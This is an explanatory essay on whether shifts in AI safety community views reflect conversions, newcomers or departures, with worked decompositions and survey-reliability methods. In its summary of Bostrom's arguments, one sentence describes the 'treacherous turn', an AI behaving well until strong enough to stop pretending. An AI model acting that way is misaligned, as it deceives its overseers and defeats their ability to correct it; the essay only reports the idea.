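# How to tell whether people in AI safety changed their minds or new people arrived with different views

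## The question: changed minds, new people or a change of emphasis

The AI safety community is a network of researchers, funders, policy staff and writers who try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. It has no membership list or agreed boundary. Many of its members came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, or hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. Most advocates for AI safety come from these and neighbouring circles, according to Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), but a growing number of newcomers have no ties to them.

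Average opinion in this community changes, but you can't tell why from the average alone. Members may have changed their minds, people who already thought differently may have joined, or people who held the old view may have gradually left.

When a group is compared on two dates, *stayers* are people who belong to it on both, *entrants* only on the later one, and *leavers* only on the earlier one. A *conversion* is a change in one person's view between the two dates, in either direction. A *composition effect* is the part of a change in the group's average view that comes from changes in who belongs to it, and not from anyone changing their mind. If 60 people in a group of 100 expect a sudden leap in AI, and the group then gains 100 recruits of whom only 10 expect one, the share falls from 60% to 35% even though nobody has converted. With a record of who belonged when and what each of them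 thought, we could calculate how much of any such change came from conversion, entry and exit. The AI safety community has mostly lacked such a record and has had to argue from memory.

### From one argument to many

Several people noticed what seemed to be a shift between roughly 2016 and 2020, from fear of a sudden jump in what AI could do to worry about more gradual and varied dangers.

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, describes how the arguments changed, starting from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. The book focuses on the alignment problem, the difficulty of building an AI that pursues the goals its makers intend, and concludes that an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as final) is a likely outcome. Its argument relies heavily on the assumption that superintelligent AI will probably arrive in a discontinuous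 jump. A system needs to leap well ahead of every other system to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over the rest of the world. The leap also has to be sudden, or engineers could solve alignment by trial and error. And the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, is much less plausible if weaker systems have already tried to deceive people and failed.

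The later arguments drop some of this. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the alignment problem but not the jump. They described misaligned AIs spreading through the economy while human values slowly fade from prominence. Other writers pointed to dangers that don't need misalignment, such as malicious use, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. The newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and *A shift in arguments for AI risk* also notes that it was often unclear which argument motivated which person. This makes it hard to count how many people changed their minds, because nobody can tell whether someone stopped believing an argument if there is no record of what they believed at the start.

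People also disagree about how large the shift was. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes it as a loss of confidence specifically in a discontinuous takeoff, not a change in basic assumptions. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.) Both descriptions could fit the same people. Someone whose estimate of a sudden jump falls from 60% to 30% no longer thinks a jump is more likely than not, while someone who goes from 40% to 10% has moved just as far but would still give the same answer to that question.

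### Ngo's three explanations

Richard Ngo, then new to the field, went to a 2019 conference on beneficial AI and noticed that people had very different reasons for caring about safety. He counted at least six arguments, each of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. One was the old fear of an AI that single-mindedly maximises a badly chosen goal, and another was misuse by humans. The most general was that AI will have an enormous impact, so it is worth finding out how to steer it. The variety bothered him a little. He wrote that a field keeping its conclusion while changing its reasons is a warning sign of motivated cognition, meaning reasoning that starts from the answer one wants.

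Wei Dai, who had taken part in these debates since the early days, thought this was somewhat unfair to the founders. Dai replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the start, but perhaps nobody had written them up as clearly. Early writers wanted a single dominant AI partly because they feared that competition among many AIs would end badly, which is close to one of the newer worries on Ngo's list.

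Ngo answered by saying what he thought had changed over the previous decade. People now worried more about how to make an AI adopt any intended goal at all, and less about an AI rewriting itself into ever greater intelligence. A larger share of safety researchers, he believed, expected a slow takeoff. He warned that he might be wrong about all this, and offered three possible causes, which could operate together:

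- The proponents of the original arguments never changed their minds, but those arguments drew in new people, who then disagreed with them and worked out perspectives of their own.
- Some of the original proponents changed their minds significantly.
- Readers misunderstood the proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, and only the emphasis moved.

He would have been rather surprised if any one of these explained everything. Another commenter thought the shift was mostly a change of emphasis, with small amounts of the other two. In this commenter's view, successes in narrow AI had made it easier to imagine people building a dangerous system component by component, so writers no longer had to rely on the idea of an AI that improves itself.

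Whether the newcomers in this scheme count as new people or changed minds depends on the date of the first survey. Ngo describes them as joining *because of* the original arguments and disagreeing afterwards, so presumably they found those arguments persuasive when they joined. If we compare the community of 2010 with that of 2019, they are entrants who lower the average agreement with those arguments. If the first survey takes place a month after they joined, they are stayers who changed their minds. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who left university in 2016, may be an example. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that he had found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first encountered them and now had "a number of qualms".

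A reader of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* raised a possibility that Ngo had left out. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger of AI was bad people using it, and the community may just have redrawn its boundary so that they are now "inside the fence". They may not have changed their minds or even started talking more. A count would then include them as new arrivals even though only the boundary had moved, and their arrival date would depend a good deal on whether a researcher defines the community by, say, conference attendance or by what people work on.

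Ngo and Dai then argued about whether these shifts should make a person less confident that AI safety matters. Ngo thought that dissent among newcomers and conversion among founders would both be weak evidence against its importance. Dai objected that even an important field will see some of each, so they count against AI safety only if there is more of them than one would expect in an important field. Ngo didn't accept that the expected amount was a special threshold. He had found more shifts than he had thought there were, so his opinion of the original arguments had fallen from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and his confidence in the field had fallen slightly too. They had partly misunderstood each other. Dai had been thinking of someone who had not yet taken any shifts into account, and agreed that a person who finds more shifts than they had thought there were should lose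 some confidence.

Bayes' rule makes the remaining issue fairly clear:

odds after = odds before × P(shift | field is important) / P(shift | field is unimportant)

Suppose an important field would go through this much turnover in its arguments 60% of the time and an unimportant one 80% of the time. Someone who began with odds of 4 to 1 that the field is important should move to 3 to 1 after seeing the turnover, a drop from 80% to 75%. If both kinds of field were equally likely to show the turnover, it would not be evidence either way. So Ngo is right that the expected amount of turnover has no special significance, and Dai is right that the mere existence of shifts proves little. Neither had a way to estimate the two percentages, which should be close together if only emphasis changed and nobody's beliefs did.

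### Garfinkel, Daniel and Shah

The subject came up again in 2020, when Ben Garfinkel took questions on the EA Forum. One person asked whether EA had come to prioritise AI risk because people were overconfident, because everyone deferred to everyone else, or because nobody had examined the arguments properly. Garfinkel felt that something had gone wrong, though he wasn't sure what. He recalled a strong feeling, a few years earlier, that AI was by far the most urgent problem and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can) would probably come soon and suddenly. He remembered it being an open question whether to encourage people to take doctorates in machine learning, because it might be too late by the time they graduated. He allowed that this memory might be an exaggeration, but he was "pretty confident" that average views had really shifted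 over the previous three years, with less belief that progress would be sudden or that advanced AI would arrive very soon, more diverse concerns, and less gloom overall.

Garfinkel had trouble explaining the shift. New evidence could not fully explain it, since people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and in some cases had. Members may have misread their own leading figures, who were less certain and more optimistic than their reputation. Many less gloomy people may also have joined and gained influence. Elsewhere in the thread, Garfinkel told Dai that a lot of people, himself included, had become more sceptical of the classic arguments, and he thought a 2018 post by Christiano against a fast takeoff had done much to shift opinion. His account therefore includes both changed minds and new people, in unknown proportions.

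Max Daniel, another participant, mostly didn't recognise the picture. When he first talked to EA researchers about AI in mid-2016, the main camps were already visible. They were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its mathematical approach to the problem, and Christiano, who wanted to work on aligning the kind of systems machine learning already produces. By the summer of 2017 Daniel was hearing staff at key organisations say that something else had replaced the Bostrom picture. Most people he could think of who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same view three years later. One influential researcher with extremely short timelines had, if anything, shortened them. Daniel thought the change came from a younger generation, who tended to have a machine learning background and to side with Christiano over MIRI. A few of them (he named Rohin Shah, Adam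 Gleave and Garfinkel) were now prominent enough to alter the range of views among the people others looked to. He called this "arguably" a largely sociological phenomenon, because machine learning had had some spectacular successes and so more people had that training.

Shah replied that his own experience matched Garfinkel's better, and that Daniel was wrong about these people's backgrounds, since none of them had come from machine learning. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, Garfinkel was in international relations, and Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that all of them had taken up machine learning *because* they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought machine learning would achieve more.

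Shah's version reverses cause and effect. In the sociological explanation, a boom in machine learning produces graduates who bring their discipline's opinions with them, and the average view shifts whether or not the old arguments were good. In Shah's version, people considered the arguments, found MIRI's approach unconvincing, and then chose their field accordingly. A survey would show the same correlation between working in machine learning and agreeing with Christiano in either case. Daniel conceded the point for the people he had named and edited his comment, though he still had the impression of a larger influx of people with machine learning backgrounds. He noted that he was a counterexample himself, since he had trained in pure mathematics and had long been sceptical of MIRI's research.

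Shah's correction covers four people, and he is guessing at the motives of three of them. It is also compatible with a composition effect, since Shah and Gleave could have moved the average view by entering the field, whatever led them to their views. But the correction weakens the inference that if new people caused the change, the arguments had nothing to do with it.

Daniel and Garfinkel may also have been describing different groups. Daniel's evidence was about people who already had a considered view in 2017. It left out people who had picked up an opinion from those around them, who are probably the most likely to change their minds. Garfinkel was talking about averages, which include them. Daniel partly conceded this when he said that any consistent change must have happened mostly among people he rarely met, or more than three years earlier. Geography may also have mattered. Daniel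 couldn't recall anyone seriously saying that it was too late to start a doctorate, but Shah had heard people say so and wondered whether it was a Bay Area habit that hadn't reached Europe. Each of them was describing his own acquaintances from memory, which is subject to ordinary errors.

### Why it matters who moved

If a researcher gives up an argument they have known for ten years and built a career on, something persuaded them against their own interest, and an outsider has good reason to ask what it was. If an organisation hires fifty people because they like its new research agenda, the community's average view may move just as far, but the outsider learns only about a hiring policy. Similarly, if doubters get tired of arguing and leave, those who remain look more unanimous even though they have learned nothing new.

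Conversions are not always better evidence than the arrival of new people. Garfinkel thought the community had been too deferential, and Daniel, who disagreed with him about much else, had seen this too. Daniel remembered people in 2016 and 2017 poring over brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand, and a period of excitement because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", when it was unclear who these people were or how short their timelines were. If twenty people change their minds because of one rumour, they provide at most one piece of evidence. Newcomers who worked out their views before they joined, as Shah suggests he and the others did, could well provide more, because they reached those views separately.

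Crooked Timber argues that even newcomers with no link to EA or longtermism must pass through institutions that the field's "epistemic culture" has shaped. Funders and employers can select recruits for their opinions, which is a composition effect, and colleagues can then persuade those recruits to adopt more of the field's views, which is conversion. A survey that first reaches these people two years into the job will have trouble distinguishing the two.

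### The same question in 2026

The same question applies to shifts since the debates of 2016 to 2020. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observed that longtermists who a decade earlier had concentrated on events that would kill everyone now often worked on dangers that would leave people alive, above all the concentration of extreme power among a few people. She could see good reasons for the change. Alignment looked more promising than some had expected, AI was advancing continuously and fairly fast, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control it, and the American government was in a worse state than she had hoped. She could also see reasons unrelated to the merits, such as concentrated power being an easier danger to explain to allies who don't think about the far future. Hutchinson had shifted somewhat herself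 and was nervous that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist".

The replies nearly reproduced Ngo's list, apparently unintentionally. Tristan Katz suggested a composition effect. Many of the people who talked about AI safety when it was new and odd were longtermists, Katz argued, but it had since become a mainstream concern, so the typical member was naturally less of one. Hutchinson answered that she had meant conversion, that is, people who had identified as longtermists for years and had changed what they worked on. A commenter called jackva thought the shift might be "entirely explainable" by what resonates with a broader public, which is a change of emphasis. Jordan Arel speculated that many of those who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists because the label had become a liability. Any survey that asked people whether they identify as longtermists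 would count them as having left, even if their beliefs about extinction had not changed.

Tobias Häberli agreed that a shift had happened over the past two years, but he remembered EAs two or three years ago as *unusually* preoccupied with extinction compared with a decade ago. If so, part of the change is a return to normal. Ben Millwood described moving from simple extinction scenarios to a longer and more detailed list of worries. He had been assuming that the community had moved the same way, but added that the ideas might have been new only to him. If every member makes that move, and novices arrive as fast as experienced members leave, the community's average view stays the same even though nearly everyone who stays changes their mind.

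Hutchinson pointed out in the discussion that how a reader should respond to the trend depends on its cause. An argument for caring about how good the future is, and not only whether there is one, had been circulating since the late 2010s. If the shift happened because more people read that argument, those who had read it years ago should change their views less than if the shift came from new information about how hard alignment is.

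The only numbers in the discussion came from the philosopher William MacAskill, who had polled attendees at a February 2026 summit on existential security. The sixteen people who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among nine priorities, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was small and self-selected. Even a much larger poll could not have shown whether opinion had changed, because a single poll measures opinion at only one point in time.

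Showing a change takes at least two measurements, and there are two main ways to get them. A *repeated cross-section* puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. It can show that the average moved, but it doesn't follow individuals, so on its own it can't rule out either Katz's explanation or Hutchinson's. A *panel* questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show directly whether they changed their minds, at least among those who keep answering. It covers newcomers only if it adds them as they arrive. No known panel has followed a representative group of AI safety researchers.

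## Splitting a change in the average into conversion, entry and exit

Splitting a change in a group's average view into conversion, entry and exit needs only school arithmetic. It takes more care to decide what each part means and to work out how much we can still learn when the records are missing.

### The identity

Let M1 and M2 be the group's average view on the earlier and later dates. The average can be the percentage who agree with a statement, or the mean of a number each person gives, such as a probability. S1 and S2 are the stayers' averages on the two dates, L1 is the leavers' average on the earlier date, and E2 is the entrants' average on the later date. Leavers make up a share l of the earlier group, and entrants make up a share e of the later group.

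On the earlier date the group consists of stayers and leavers, so

M1 = (1 − l) × S1 + l × L1 = S1 + l × (L1 − S1)

On the later date it consists of stayers and entrants:

M2 = (1 − e) × S2 + e × E2 = S2 + e × (E2 − S2)

Subtracting one from the other gives

M2 − M1 = (S2 − S1) + e × (E2 − S2) − l × (L1 − S1)

The term S2 − S1 is conversion, the change in the average view of the people who stayed. The term with e is the effect of entry, which depends on how many people joined and how far their average view differs from that of the stayers *on the same date*. Newcomers who agree on average with the stayers contribute nothing, however many there are. The term with l is the effect of exit, and it has a minus sign because the average falls when supporters leave.

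Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, derived the same equation for firms. An industry can become more productive because its surviving firms improve, productive firms open or unproductive ones close. Their counterfactual interpretation of each term also applies to opinions. Conversion is the change we would have seen if nobody had joined or left. The entry term is how much adding the entrants changes the later average, and the exit term is how much removing the leavers changes the earlier one.

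These what-ifs hold everybody's views fixed, but in real communities people's views can depend on who else is there. If newcomers argue the old members out of a belief, the change counts as conversion even though it wouldn't have happened without the newcomers. The identity only divides the change in the average into parts, so a claim about what caused it needs other evidence.

The identity holds for means and percentages but not for medians, which people usually use to summarise AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level). An analyst can instead convert the forecasts into a percentage, such as the share of people who expect human-level AI by 2035, and split the change in that percentage.

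### One fall, three histories

Imagine a group that grows from 100 people to 400 over five years. Eighty of the original members stay, 20 leave and 320 join, so l is 0.2 and e is 0.8. Support for some view falls from 60% to 31%, a drop of 29 percentage points. At least three quite different histories fit those facts:

| History | Stayers | Leavers at the start | Entrants at the end | Conversion | Entry | Exit |
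|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers disagree | 60% → 55% | 60% | 25% | −5 | −24 | 0 |
| Stayers convert | 60% → 31% | 60% | 31% | −29 | 0 | 0 |
| Supporters leave | 50% → 55% | 100% | 25% | +5 | −24 | −10 |

When newcomers disagree, the entry term is 0.8 × (25 − 55), or −24 points, and the stayers' average has barely changed. The number of people who hold the view rose from 60 to 124, although their share of the group fell by about half. When stayers convert, newcomers hold the view at the same rate as stayers, so the average would have reached 31% without any recruitment.

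The history in which supporters leave is the most misleading. All 20 people who left held the view, so only 40 of the 80 who stayed held it at the start. By the end, 44 of them did. The people who stayed moved *towards* the view, but an observer who saw only the group's average, or even the average of its longest-serving members on each date, would conclude that they had moved away from it.

### What we can infer when nobody was followed

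Usually all we have is the two averages and a rough idea of how much the group grew. That can still be enough to set limits. The entrants' support has to lie somewhere between 0 and 100%, so the equation for M2 puts the stayers' later support between

(M2 − e) / (1 − e) and M2 / (1 − e)

with both ends cut off at 0 and 1. The upper end is the case where every entrant rejects the view, so that all the remaining supporters are stayers. At the lower end every entrant holds it.

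For the group that quadrupled, with M2 at 0.31 and e at 0.8, the formula gives a range from −2.45 to 1.55 for the stayers' support. Support can only lie between 0 and 1 (0% and 100%), so the formula doesn't narrow the possibilities. If entrants instead made up only a fifth of the later group, the stayers' support would lie between 14% and 39%. If the stayers had started at 60%, their support would have fallen by at least 21 points, whatever the newcomers thought.

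Without a record of who left, we don't know where the stayers started either. By the same reasoning, their starting point, S1, lies between (M1 − l) / (1 − l) and M1 / (1 − l). For a group that began at 60% and lost a fifth of its members, S1 could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, so the fall we can be sure of shrinks from 21 points to 11.

If leavers held the same views as stayers, entry alone can lower the average by at most e × M1 or raise it by at most e × (1 − M1). In that case, if a group starts at 60% and newcomers make up one-fifth of it at the end, a fall of more than 12 points or a rise of more than 8 must involve some conversion, while a smaller change might involve none.

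### How fast the AI safety field has grown

So a lot depends on e. In 2025, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. An estimate made in 2022 put the total at about 400, including 300 in technical research.

If nobody left between those dates, entrants made up 64% of the field in 2025. If one person in five left, entrants made up 71%. Even at 64%, a view that 60% of the field held in 2022 could have dropped to 22% by 2025 without any stayer changing their mind, if no entrant held it. Two surveys three years apart would therefore have to show a very large change before anyone could infer conversion from the averages alone.

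The limits are more useful when the gap between measurements is shorter. Growth curves fitted to the 2025 data give annual increases of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, or roughly 25% overall. If nobody leaves, the newcomers' share, e, is almost exactly 0.2 after one year, which is where the limits start to be useful. If a tenth of the field also leaves each year, e rises to 0.28, and the conversion guaranteed by a one-year fall from 60% to 31% drops to about 12 or 13 points.

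All of these numbers are rough, because they rest on guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The growth curves use each organisation's 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. Comparing the separate totals for 2022 and 2025 makes growth look too fast, because part of the increase comes from finding organisations that the earlier estimate had missed. Both totals leave out academics who do similar work without calling it AI safety.

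The leavers' share is harder to estimate. Many people enter the field through fellowships, which are short training programmes with a mentor. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* introduces a dataset of fellowship alumni, but lists as an open question what percentage still work in AI safety one, two or three years later.

A different definition of membership gives a very different e. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. It classified 34 papers as AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 0.5% and 6.4% of all accepted papers. These figures count papers rather than people, but *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of active authors accounts for nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers. If the number of safety authors grew as fast as the number of safety papers,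 at least 97% of the 2025 authors were new since 2020. With e that high, the limits are informative only when the later group is nearly unanimous.

Turnover is also very high when a community is defined by authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom across AI safety and AI ethics, and only about 22% of the authors in its dataset had more than one paper. Someone who publishes once can't be a stayer between two publication years, so by definition nearly four-fifths of these authors can't be counted as converts.

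### The choice of baseline

The identity compares entrants with stayers on the later date. Other comparisons also add up to the right total but can split it very differently. Melitz and Polanec compare their method with two that economists had been using. One measures every group of firms against the overall average on the earlier date, and the other uses the midpoint of the overall averages on the two dates.

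In the history where newcomers disagree, the same set of opinions gives different splits depending on the baseline. The identity gives −5 for conversion and −24 for entry. Using the earlier average of 60% as the baseline changes these to −1 and −28. Using the midpoint of 45.5% gives about −10 for conversion, −16 for entry and −3 for exit, although the leavers had exactly the same views as everyone else when they left.

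The history in which stayers convert gives a clearer reason to choose one baseline over another, because stayers and entrants both end at 31%. Measured against the earlier average, entrants account for 23 of the 29 points, but removing them all would leave the later average at 31%. Comparing entrants with stayers at the same date is therefore the better way to tell whether opinion would have moved without recruitment.

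The choice of baseline also matters in real data. In Slovenian manufacturing, labour productivity rose by about 50 log points (a logarithmic measure of growth) between 1995 and 2000. New firms were less productive than surviving ones throughout, so the method of Melitz and Polanec gives entry a contribution of −2 points. The midpoint baseline gives it +4, and the earlier-average baseline nearly +10. These two older methods attribute to new firms some of the growth that was happening across the whole industry. Measuring newcomers to AI safety against the community of five years ago would lead to the same mistake whenever the existing members had also changed their views.

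Baselines matter in a slightly different way when an analyst knows people's categories but not their identities. The standard tool is a decomposition that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. It splits the difference between two weighted means into the part due to differences in the share of people in each category and the part due to differences in the average within each category (Riffe 2024).

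Technical staff made up 75% of the field in the 2022 estimate and about 55% in the 2025 one. Suppose that 60% of technical staff and 20% of everyone else hold some view in both years (these opinion figures are invented). The share of the whole field that holds it falls from 50% to 42%, only because policy work grew faster.

If support in the technical group also falls to 50%, the average ends at 36.5%, a fall of 13.5 points. If we value the change in shares at the old opinions, it accounts for 8 points and changed opinions for 5.5. If we use the new opinions, the split is 6 and 7.5. Kitagawa averaged the two, which gives 7 and 6.5. Some analysts instead report the overlap as a separate interaction term. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* does this for American support for laws against interracial marriage, where the term was negligible. In our invented example it is 2 points, enough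 to change which effect looks bigger.

The result also depends on how accurate the shares are. If we run the fitted growth rates backwards from 2025, we get an estimate of about 60% for technical staff's share of the field in 2022, not 75%. Using that estimate and holding opinions constant, the average would fall by 2 points instead of 8.

Vaupel and Canudas Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, proved a related formula for continuous change. Its compositional part is the covariance between the subgroups' averages and their growth rates, so the overall average moves towards the fastest-growing subgroup even if no subgroup's average changes. But a change of opinion within a subgroup isn't necessarily conversion, because the subgroup's members change too. Most of the technical researchers of 2025 were not technical researchers in 2022.

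### Using the year in which people joined

A survey can come closer to estimating the terms of the identity, without tracking the same people over time, if it asks each respondent when they joined. Sociologists use year of birth in the same way. Firebaugh's *Where does social change come from?* shows how to separate individual change from turnover using repeated surveys of different people, and applies the method to American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988.

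Adapted to a community that people join, his approach pools the answers from all the surveys and fits

support = constant + b × survey year + c × entry year

Here b is the yearly change among people who joined at the same time, and c is the difference between one year's intake and the next when both answer in the same survey. Multiplying b by the number of years between surveys gives the change within entry cohorts. Multiplying c by the change in the average entry year gives the effect of turnover.

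Suppose the group that quadrupled was surveyed in 2020 and 2025. Its original members joined in 2016 on average and its newcomers in mid-2023, so the average entry year moves from 2016 to 2022. If b is −1 point and c is −4 points, the change within cohorts is 5 × −1 = −5 points and turnover contributes 6 × −4 = −24 points. These are the same figures as in the history in which newcomers disagree, and the analyst can get them without matching anyone across surveys. With real data, the two parts add up this closely to the total change only if the trends are close to straight lines.

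The regression would give the same −5 and −24 for the history in which supporters leave, because change within a cohort combines conversion and exit. Support in the cohorts that joined before 2020 falls from 60% in the first survey to 55% in the second, and the regression can't separate that fall into a 5-point rise among the people who stayed and a 10-point drop from departures.

*Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, which splits trends in 42 questions from the US General Social Survey, calls all change within cohorts "conversion". This works well enough for a national population, which people leave mainly by dying or emigrating. It works less well for AI safety, because people can leave the field by changing jobs, and losing faith in its arguments is an obvious reason to do so.

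Analysts often also want to know why the stayers changed their views. Years of membership may slowly change people, or events such as a startling new model may affect everyone at once. Newcomers may differ because their cohort really is different, or just because they are new. Separating these explanations runs into what sociologists call the age-period-cohort problem. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* traces it to the fact that age equals the survey year minus the year of birth. Likewise, a member's tenure equals the survey year minus the entry year. Because any two of these determine the third, no amount of data can separate their linear effects.

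The invented regression left out tenure, which amounts to assuming that tenure has no effect, and found −1 point for each survey year and −4 for each entry year. Suppose instead that support rises by 4 points with each year a person spends in the community, that events lower everyone's support by 5 points a year, and that entry year itself has no effect. These assumptions give exactly the same predictions. Stayers still fall by a net 1 point a year, and newcomers in 2025, with seven and a half years' less tenure, are still 30 points below them.

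The two accounts would lead to different advice, though, because the community could be recruiting people whose convictions differ from its own, or people who would come to share its views if news events didn't interfere.

A panel can't separate the steady effects of tenure, entry year and survey year, because each person's survey year is always their entry year plus their tenure. A bend in the trend can help, since only the steady part of each trend is impossible to assign. If support was flat for years and then dropped in every cohort just after some event, that is fairly good evidence that the event had an effect.

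We can still separate the change among stayers from the change due to newcomers. Under both accounts, each intake's average fell by 1 point a year and was 4 points below the previous intake's in the same survey. We can therefore learn how much of a change came from turnover without learning why the newcomers differ.

### Movements that cancel out

The conversion term in the identity measures the net change among stayers. In the history where newcomers disagree, the number of supporters among the 80 stayers falls from 48 to 44. Four people may have dropped the view while no one else changed their mind, or 24 may have dropped it while 20 others took it up. At the extreme, 36 of the 48 supporters could have dropped it while all 32 opponents adopted it, so that 68 of the 80 stayers changed sides and their average moved by only 5 points.

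A series of averages can't show which of these happened, even if it covers only stayers. Finding out whether people in AI safety ever change their minds requires each person's answers on both dates, and even then some of the apparent switching will be random error.

The terms can also cancel each other out, as when existing members grow more worried about a danger while less worried recruits join. People tend to look for explanations only when an average has changed, so they are unlikely to split one that has stayed flat.

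### People who change their minds before they join

The identity doesn't include what people thought while they were outside the group. If a machine learning researcher spends a year reading about AI risk, changes her mind and then takes a job in the field, she counts as an entrant, even though she has converted in the ordinary sense.

Changing who counts as a member can turn most of an entry effect into conversion. This would happen in the group of 80 stayers and 320 entrants if the entrants had been reading the group's work all along, and their support for the view had fallen from 45% on the first date to 25% five years later. If membership means having a job, conversion accounts for 5 points of the group's fall and entry for 24. If readers also count as members, and we leave aside the 20 people who left, the same 400 people are members on both dates, and their support falls from 48% to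 31%. All 17 points are then conversion, and 16 of them come from the future recruits.

The identity can entirely miss conversions to the beliefs that bring people into the field. Suppose 90% of the field's members thought in 2022 that AI might cause a catastrophe, and that by 2025 the field had nearly tripled in size and 90% of both newcomers and stayers thought so. Every term would be zero, even though several hundred people may have become convinced of this between those years and joined because of it.

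Departures can also hide conversion, because the identity uses the views leavers held on the earlier date. In the history where newcomers disagree, 12 of the 20 leavers were supporters on that date, the same proportion as among the stayers, so the exit term is zero. But all 12 might have lost their belief in 2022 and resigned because of it. If they had stayed, they would have been the largest group of converts in the data.

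To identify these cases, a researcher has to find out what entrants thought before they joined and what leavers thought after they left. Shah's claim that he and his colleagues chose machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI is evidence about entrants' earlier views, though it covers very few people.

It is also becoming harder to say when someone joins the field. Research fellowships in AI safety were expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the field's estimated staff the year before. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and their fellows then spend weeks or months with a mentor who has strong opinions about which problems matter. If a mentor changes a fellow's mind, the change counts as conversion if membership starts at admission, but as part of the difference between entrants and stayers if membership starts with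 the first job.

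## Telling a changed mind from a changed answer

A panel survey records what people said on each date, which isn't always what they believed. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% one year and 30% the next may have learned something alarming. Or they may have been in a gloomier mood, misread the question, or never had a firm number and picked a plausible one each time. If we count everyone whose answer changed, we will usually overestimate how many people changed their minds.

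### What random error does on its own

A simple model of an answer has three parts:

answer = view at the start + lasting change since then + random error

The error covers anything that affects a person's answer in one round of the survey but not the next, such as a slip, a mood or an article they read that morning.

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 600 support some view and 400 oppose it. Nobody changes their mind between two rounds of a survey, but each person has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer in each round. In both rounds, 580 people say they support the view (540 real supporters and 40 opponents who answered wrongly). But 180 people give different answers in the two rounds, 90 in each direction. A researcher who took the answers literally would report that 16% of supporters had abandoned the view and 21% of opponents had adopted it.

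Errors distort the average much less than the count of switchers. The average is 58% in both rounds, so the conversion term in the last section's identity is correctly zero. But errors do make real changes in a percentage look smaller, because they pull every percentage towards 50%. If support really fell from 60% to 30%, the survey would show a fall from 58% to 34%.

Error also affects numerical answers, in a way that looks like people becoming more moderate. Suppose a group's average estimate of some risk is 30%, and the question has a *reliability* of 0.7. Reliability is how closely a person's answers agree when the question is repeated and the view has not changed. Here it means that 70% of the variation between people's answers comes from differences in their views and 30% from error. If nobody changes their mind, then roughly

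expected second answer = 30 + 0.7 × (first answer − 30)

People who first said 60% will average 51% the next time, and people who first said 10% will average 16%. This is regression to the mean. The people who gave the highest answers in the first round include many whose error happened to push them up, and there is no reason to expect the same error next time. The overall spread of answers stays the same because other people's errors now push them to the extremes. If a study re-interviewed only the most worried respondents, their average answer would fall even if none of them had changed their minds.

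A reliability of 0.7 is fairly ordinary. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* assessed 293 questions from that long-running survey of American adults and found that 62 had a reliability above 0.85, 71 were between 0.70 and 0.85, and more than half were below 0.70. Questions about facts were generally more reliable than questions about opinions.

### Why it takes three rounds

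With two rounds, nobody can tell how much of the difference between people's answers is error and how much is real change. If reliability is the same in both rounds, the correlation between the two sets of answers is

r12 = reliability × stability

where stability is the correlation between people's actual views on the two dates. A correlation of 0.63 could come from a reliability of 0.7 and a stability of 0.9. It could equally come from perfectly reliable answers and a lot of real change, or from unreliable answers and no change at all.

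A third round helps because real changes accumulate and random errors don't. If people's views are drifting, their first and third answers should resemble each other less than their first and second do. If all the differences are error, the first and third answers should be just as similar. Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, sets out a solution that Heise published in 1969:

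reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from round 1 to round 2 = r13 / r23

Suppose that neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.63. The correlation between the first and third rounds then settles the matter:

| Correlation of rounds 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability between neighbouring rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The formulas assume, among other things, that errors in different rounds are independent. If people remember their last answer and repeat it, the question looks more reliable than it is, and Alwin notes that reliability estimates tend to be higher when the rounds are close together. This could be a problem in AI safety, where some people have published their forecasts and would be embarrassed to contradict them by accident.

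Heise also assumed that reliability stays the same across rounds. One could instead assume that the amount of error stays the same. Neither assumption is obviously true of people who are learning about a subject during the panel, but both give the same reliability for the middle round.

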